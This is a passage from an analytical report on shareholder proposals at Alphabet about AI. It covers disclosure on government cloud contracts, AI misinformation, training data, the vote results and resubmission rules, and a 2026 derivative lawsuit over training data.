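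These safeguards mostly protect a customer's data from Google and from other governments. Zevin was worried about cases in which the government is the customer. In those cases, limits on Google's use of the data do not restrain the government, and an assessment by the customer leaves the government to judge its own conduct.

The board's argument about existing disclosure has a similar gap. Since 2010 Google has published a Transparency Report with figures by country on government requests for user information and content removal. The figures are useful evidence about censorship and access to personal data, which were part of Zevin's request. But they would not cover a ministry that analyses its own drone footage on Google Cloud, because that involves neither kind of government request. The board also cited its annual report on responsible AI, which explains how Google manages AI risks in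 general.

In its reply, the board pointed to oversight by the Risk and Compliance Committee but did not mention Nimbus. It also did not say whether the committee had reviewed any government contract, or what would lead it to do so.

An earlier case suggests Alphabet already has some of the information investors want. In 2023 the campaign group SumOfUs led a proposal for a report on Google's data centres in countries with poor human rights records. Google had said it obtained an independent human rights assessment of its planned cloud operations in Saudi Arabia and acted on the findings. SumOfUs complained that Google had published neither the assessment nor the actions. Alphabet's board cited the assessment in its reply as evidence of care, but did not dispute that it was unpublished. The proposal got 13% support, or about 35% among outside shareholders.

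The board's best evidence of outside scrutiny in 2023 was an assessment by the Global Network Initiative, a group of companies, investors, academics and civil society organisations that periodically reviews how Google protects free expression and privacy. In 2022 the group found that Google was making good-faith efforts and improving. This was an independent check on Google's procedures, but investors cannot judge from such a general finding whether safeguards work in a particular contract.

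The report Zevin requested in 2026 might not have told them either. Zevin's 2025 proposal required an independent author, but the new one did not, so Alphabet could have written the report itself, leaving out proprietary information and the terms of the Nimbus contract. The report could still have been useful if it explained which contracts need special approval, who can refuse them, and what Google does when it suspects misuse.

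### The 2026 vote

Zevin had 34 co-filers and the backing of more than 40 institutional investors managing a combined $1.15 trillion. Most of that money was invested elsewhere, so the group had less voting power at Alphabet's meeting than the total suggests. The filers' Alphabet shares were worth about $2.2 billion, or 0.05% of the company. At the share price of the time, that was about 6 million shares, which could account for less than 1% of the votes the proposal received.

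Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), a much larger investor that runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, announced before the meeting that it would vote for the proposal. Anima, one of the firms that supported the 2023 review of the Audit and Compliance Committee, also voted in favour. It told PRI that more information on the costs and risks of using personal data would help shareholders judge the company's oversight.

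JLens, an investor group affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League, campaigned against the proposal. By Zevin's account, JLens said the proposal's purpose was to stigmatise Alphabet's business with Israel. Zevin replied that the request was global and did not ask for an assessment of Nimbus. The resolution names no country, which supports Zevin's reply. But Zevin made the objection easier to raise by citing Nimbus as the only government contract in the supporting statement. The 2025 version had used examples from several countries.

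Alphabet's *2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders* (2026) reports 744 million votes for and 11,588 million against, or 6.01% support. Estimated outside support was about 16%, or 18.5% by the method in *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*. That was higher than for Zevin's 2025 proposal, at a time when support for AI proposals at large technology companies was falling. The new wording, NBIM's backing and the news about the Pentagon may all have helped, but the totals cannot show how much each contributed.

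The investors had asked to meet Alphabet's management after the board opposed the proposal. It is unclear whether Alphabet agreed, and there is no clear sign that it changed its policies in response. Zevin's chance of another vote in 2027 depends partly on whether Alphabet treats the 2026 proposal as a new subject. If it does, the 6% of votes the proposal received is enough for Zevin to submit it again. If Alphabet treats it as a second vote on the 2025 subject, the proposal needed 15%, and Alphabet can leave a 2027 version off the ballot.

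## Proposals on AI misinformation and training data

Other shareholders have asked about the false statements Google's AI models produce and the data Google trains them on. Arjuna Capital, a US investment firm, led a 2024 proposal on misinformation that nearly half of outside shareholders seem to have supported. A 2026 proposal on the same subject from Vancity Investment Management, a Canadian firm, won about half as much support. The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative group, filed the proposal on training data, which got more votes in 2026 than any other proposal about AI.

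| Year | Lead filer | Subject | Support | Estimated outside support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Trillium | Algorithms | 17.0% | about 45% |
| 2024 | Arjuna | AI misinformation | 17.6% | about 47% |
| 2025 | NLPC | Training data | 12.3% | about 33% |
| 2026 | NLPC | Training data | 12.2% | about 32% |
| 2026 | Vancity | AI misinformation | 9.3% | about 25% |

The estimates exclude votes by directors and executive officers. Excluding all Class B shares, as *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* does, gives 37.6% support for NLPC's 2026 proposal and 28.6% for Vancity's.

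### From algorithms to misinformation

In 2023 Trillium Asset Management, acting for a John Hancock fund, asked Alphabet to publish more about its algorithms. It left the details to managers but suggested covering error rates, how the algorithms target ads, and how they affect users. Most of its evidence in Alphabet's 2023 proxy statement concerned discrimination and extremism. For example, it cited a New Zealand inquiry which found that YouTube had helped radicalise the man who murdered 51 people at mosques in Christchurch.

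The board replied that more detail could reveal trade secrets and help people manipulate Google's services. Manipulation is a real danger if Google discloses the rules that rank search results, because spammers would study them closely. The danger is a weaker reason to withhold error rates, because knowing how often a system fails does not usually show anyone how to exploit it. Alphabet counted 2.178 billion votes for the proposal.

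Trillium turned to the committee charter the next year, and Arjuna filed the proposal on misinformation for the shareholder Stephen Schewel. The co-filers included Open MIC, a nonprofit that campaigns with investors on technology, and the campaign group Ekō, formerly SumOfUs. The filers asked the board for an annual report on the risks that AI-generated falsehoods posed to Alphabet and the public. The report would also explain how Alphabet planned to remedy the harm and measure its success.

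Elections were due that year in the United States, India, Mexico and Russia, and Arjuna warned that generative AI made convincing falsehoods much cheaper to produce. It cited a test in which a Google chat model made things up 27% of the time, the highest rate of any system tested. By the time shareholders voted, Google had moved to its newer Gemini models, so the figure was out of date.

Arjuna's legal argument has held up better. Section 230, a US law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, but Arjuna cited legal experts who thought it was unlikely to protect content that Alphabet's own AI produces. This possible liability gave investors a financial reason for concern even if they had no view on elections.

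In Alphabet's 2024 proxy statement, the board replied that Google tested its models before release, used software to block harmful output and gave Gemini users a button for checking answers against Google Search. Google also required advertisers to disclose realistic AI-generated people or events in election ads. The board gave no figures on how well these measures worked, which was a large part of what Arjuna wanted to know.

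Alphabet counted 2,223 million votes for the proposal and 10,396 million against. Open MIC's *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024) puts support at 45.7% of independent votes, close to the estimate in the table. A similar proposal at Meta won 56.3% of independent votes.

### Vancity's request for an outside assessment

By 2026, AI answers were a routine part of Google Search. Vancity noted that AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with its search results, had two billion monthly users, many of whom relied on the summary instead of following links. An error in a summary can mislead people who never see the source.

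Vancity took its main figures from NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of information. NewsGuard found that Gemini spread false claims nearly 17% of the time. That is a high rate for a product people consult for facts, but Vancity did not mention that the rate for AI models in general was 35%, a figure in the title of the NewsGuard report it cited. NewsGuard also found that Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, produced false images about politicians, public health and well-known brands every time a tester asked for them. This shows how easily someone can get a fake on purpose, but not how often the tool misleads an honest user.

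Vancity also listed four lawsuits as examples of harm from Google's AI falsehoods. A Brazilian court had ordered Google to pay damages, a conservative activist alleged in Delaware that Google's AI had spread lies about him, and a company sued in Minnesota over an AI Overview. In the fourth case, in Washington, Penske Media, the owner of *Rolling Stone*, sued over Google's use of its journalism in AI summaries, not over falsehoods, so the case does not belong on the list. Separately, in October 2025, Google withdrew its Gemma model from a website for developers after a US senator said it had invented serious criminal allegations about her.

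These examples support Vancity's warning about legal risk better than its warning of "epistemic collapse", in which people can no longer tell what is true. A company can lose a defamation case over one false answer even if its model is more accurate than its rivals'.

Vancity asked the board to commission an outside assessment of what more the company could do about false information, and to give shareholders a summary. Such scrutiny had some precedent. The Deccan Herald opinion column *Alphabet's AI critics are asking the wrong questions* (2025) notes that Meta had hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young to audit part of Facebook's transparency reports.

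The board replied in Alphabet's 2026 proxy statement that Google already did a great deal. In 2025, a team that tries to provoke bad output from Google's models completed more than 350 exercises. Google adds SynthID, an invisible watermark, to AI-generated text, images, audio and video. It also publishes model cards, which describe how it built each model, what the model is for and how it performed in tests. The board also mentioned several outside evaluators and the FACTS Leaderboard, a set of tests of factual accuracy.

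Investors can learn little from this about how often Google's AI gets facts wrong. The number of exercises measures effort, and the board did not say what the team found. Watermarks can expose fake videos but don't correct false answers from Gemini. Apollo Research, one of the outside evaluators, is best known for testing whether models scheme against their developers, which is a different problem from factual error. The FACTS tests come closest because they measure accuracy directly, but the board gave no scores. Investors can find test results in the model cards, though these may not match the error rate of a product with two billion users.

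The board also did not name a board committee responsible for misinformation. It mentioned only "various internal committees" whose members include senior managers and directors.

### Why support for the misinformation proposal fell

Vancity's proposal got 1,146 million votes, about half of Arjuna's total two years earlier. Much of the fall probably had little to do with misinformation. Alliance Advisors' *2025 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (2025) reports that average support for environmental and social proposals at US companies, excluding those from conservative filers, dropped from 19.7% in 2024 to 14.8% in 2025. Institutional Shareholder Services, Glass Lewis's main rival as a proxy adviser, backed more than half of environmental and social proposals in 2024 but only 12% in 2025. Many investors consult its recommendations, so the change could have greatly reduced the votes filers received.

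Support for misinformation proposals at Alphabet fell by 47% between 2024 and 2026. Support for writing AI into a committee's charter also fell, by about half, over the same period.

The request had also become more demanding. Arjuna wanted Alphabet to report on its own risks and plans, while Vancity wanted an outsider to identify further measures, which implies that the current ones are not enough. Vancity's resolution also referred to false information "on the platform" without limiting this to AI-generated content, so an investor could have read it as covering every video on YouTube.

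### NLPC and the data behind the models

Developers train AI models on vast amounts of data, much of it from the internet. NLPC argued that the internet might no longer supply enough good data, and that developers might then turn to personal information, copyrighted works or confidential business information that users had entered. It asked for an annual report on the risks from "unethical or improper usage of external data", what Alphabet did about them and how it measured the results.

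NLPC almost certainly adapted this request from Arjuna's. Both filers asked for an annual report on risks to the company's "operations and finances, and to public welfare", with an account of its remedies and how well they worked.

NLPC relied mostly on Google's privacy record as evidence. Google had settled a class action over tracking people in private browsing mode and agreed to delete the data. The plaintiffs had sought at least $5 billion. Google had also abandoned its plan to remove third-party cookies. Both are reasons to worry about how Google treats personal data, but neither concerns AI training. The closest example was an inquiry by Ireland's data protection regulator into one of Google's AI models, and NLPC did not cite any finding from it.

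In its 2026 reply, the board said Google keeps a record of all its AI models and applications that tracks where their data came from and how Google uses it. It also described a control, introduced in 2023, that lets website owners opt out of having their pages collected for AI training.

The record suggests that Alphabet already has much of the information a report would need, which weakens the case against the proposal. The control helps only website owners who know about it and use it, and the board did not say what happens to pages Google had already collected. The board also did not mention copyright, although NLPC had raised it.

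### Why a conservative group won so many votes

NLPC's reputation does not seem to explain the support for its 2025 proposal on training data. Its 2024 proposal, which asked for more openness about directors' political and charitable giving, received 36 million votes in favor, or 0.28%. The training data proposal won more than forty times that percentage.

The subject probably made the difference, because a fund that cares only about the cost of lawsuits could support the request as readily as one that cares about privacy or artists' rights. NLPC (2025) also made a commercial argument when it presented the proposal at the 2025 meeting, saying a focus on privacy could set Alphabet apart from Microsoft and Meta. Deccan Herald's columnist saw a "bipartisan consensus" behind that year's AI proposals, but thought the filers would achieve more by lobbying for an AI regulator modelled on the US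 Food and Drug Administration.

The same request won 36% support at Microsoft, according to NLPC. Microsoft has no controlling founder, so its published result measures investors' views more directly. It also gives some support to the estimate of about a third for Alphabet's outside shareholders. PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* gives 9.93% for Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg's extra votes reduce the percentage much as Page's and Brin's do at Alphabet.

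In 2025, Inspire Investing, a Christian investment firm, made a more openly political proposal, asking the board to report on how it oversaw the risk of AI bias against religious or political views. Inspire said AI companies' policies on "misinformation" and "hate speech" led their models to censor opinions on subjects such as COVID-19 and abortion. As evidence, it cited Gemini's image generator, which had depicted America's founding fathers and Nazis as black. It also cited Arjuna's proposal as a sign of growing pressure for censorship.

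The board heard from some shareholders who wanted Google to stop more false output and from others who thought it already blocked too much. It referred both Vancity and Inspire to its model cards and progress reports, which describe Google's methods. Because shareholders disagree about how much Google should filter, they also need an explanation of what it chooses to filter and why.

Proposals about political bias do badly at Alphabet. In 2026, proposals on viewpoint diversity and politicised content moderation got 0.16% and 0.21% of the vote. Support was below 1% even without Class B shares. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* infers from this that the big index fund managers opposed the proposals as firmly as insiders did.

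In 2026 Inspire switched topics and asked for a report on water use in AI development. The board replied that its sustainability reports already covered its water strategy. The proposal got 1.50% of the vote, or about 4% among outside shareholders. Trillium's request for more disclosure on climate goals, which also cited the growth of data centres, got 7.33%. Inspire's reputation may have put off some investors who support environmental proposals from other filers, though the two requests also differed in substance.

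### Whether these proposals can return

After two votes, NLPC's proposal needed 15% support to be sure of a place on the next ballot. It got 12.27% in 2026, leaving out abstentions as Rule 14a-8 does. PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* gives 12.37% for 2025. Because the 2026 vote fell short of 15%, Alphabet can exclude proposals on the subject for about three years.

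To reach 15%, NLPC needed another 337 million votes to switch from against to for. BlackRock held about 355 million votes, so if it opposed the proposal, its switch alone would have been enough. But the founders' votes are the bigger obstacle. Microsoft's 36% exceeds even the 25% threshold for a third or later vote, while at Alphabet the founders' votes keep roughly the same level of outside support below 15% of the total.

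Vancity may face the same problem. If Alphabet treats Vancity's and Arjuna's proposals as one subject, that subject has also had two votes, and the latest result was well below 15%. If Alphabet treats Vancity's proposal as new, its 9.3% support is enough for another vote. Alphabet seems to have the better argument for exclusion, because the two proposals share a subject even though they asked for different things. Inspire's water proposal missed the 5% needed for resubmission after a first vote.

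### Rosen v. Pichai

A shareholder can sue over training data without winning a vote. On 11 November 2026 Phil Rosen, an Alphabet shareholder, filed a derivative suit in a federal court in northern California. He sued all ten directors and three other executives: Anat Ashkenazi, Ruth Porat and chief legal officer Kent Walker. The main details come from Rijo (2026), *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data*.

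Rosen alleges that the defendants let Google build its AI on pirated books, images taken from websites, copied music and recordings of people's voices, while describing this work to investors as "responsible AI". He names products including Gemini, the music generator Lyria and the research assistant NotebookLM. He claims the defendants breached their duties to Alphabet, enriched themselves unjustly and broke the federal rules on proxy statements. The suit covers the period since January 2023, which includes both proxy statements in which the board opposed NLPC's report.

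Rosen also says Alphabet overpaid for its own shares. It spent $169.6 billion buying them back between April 2023 and November 2025, at prices he considers inflated because investors did not know about the legal risks. The alleged loss would be only the part of that sum Alphabet paid above a fair price. Rosen has not specified how much he wants in damages.

The defendants can answer that Alphabet did warn investors. In its 2026 proposal on AI oversight, SHARE quoted Alphabet's statement that its AI work could create risks of "intellectual property infringement or misappropriation". Rosen could reply that describing a risk as possible is misleading if the company knows the harm is already happening, but he would need evidence of what the directors knew.

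No court has ruled on any of these allegations. Rosen relies on lawsuits that authors, artists, musicians and voice professionals have brought against Google, but those suits do not prove that Google broke the law. A ruling against Google would not be enough to make its directors liable for poor oversight, because Delaware law generally requires proof that directors acted in bad faith, for example by knowingly ignoring signs of illegal conduct. Before the court considers whether they did, Rosen must normally show either that the board wrongly refused his request to sue or that it could not have judged such a request impartially.

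If Rosen wins, the court could order the defendants to pay damages and return some of their compensation. The money would go to Alphabet, not to him. The court could also order changes to how the board oversees compliance with copyright law and with privacy law on biometric data such as voiceprints. A settlement could include similar changes, as one did in the antitrust case that led to the Risk and Compliance Committee. As of 29 November 2026, Alphabet had not filed a response.
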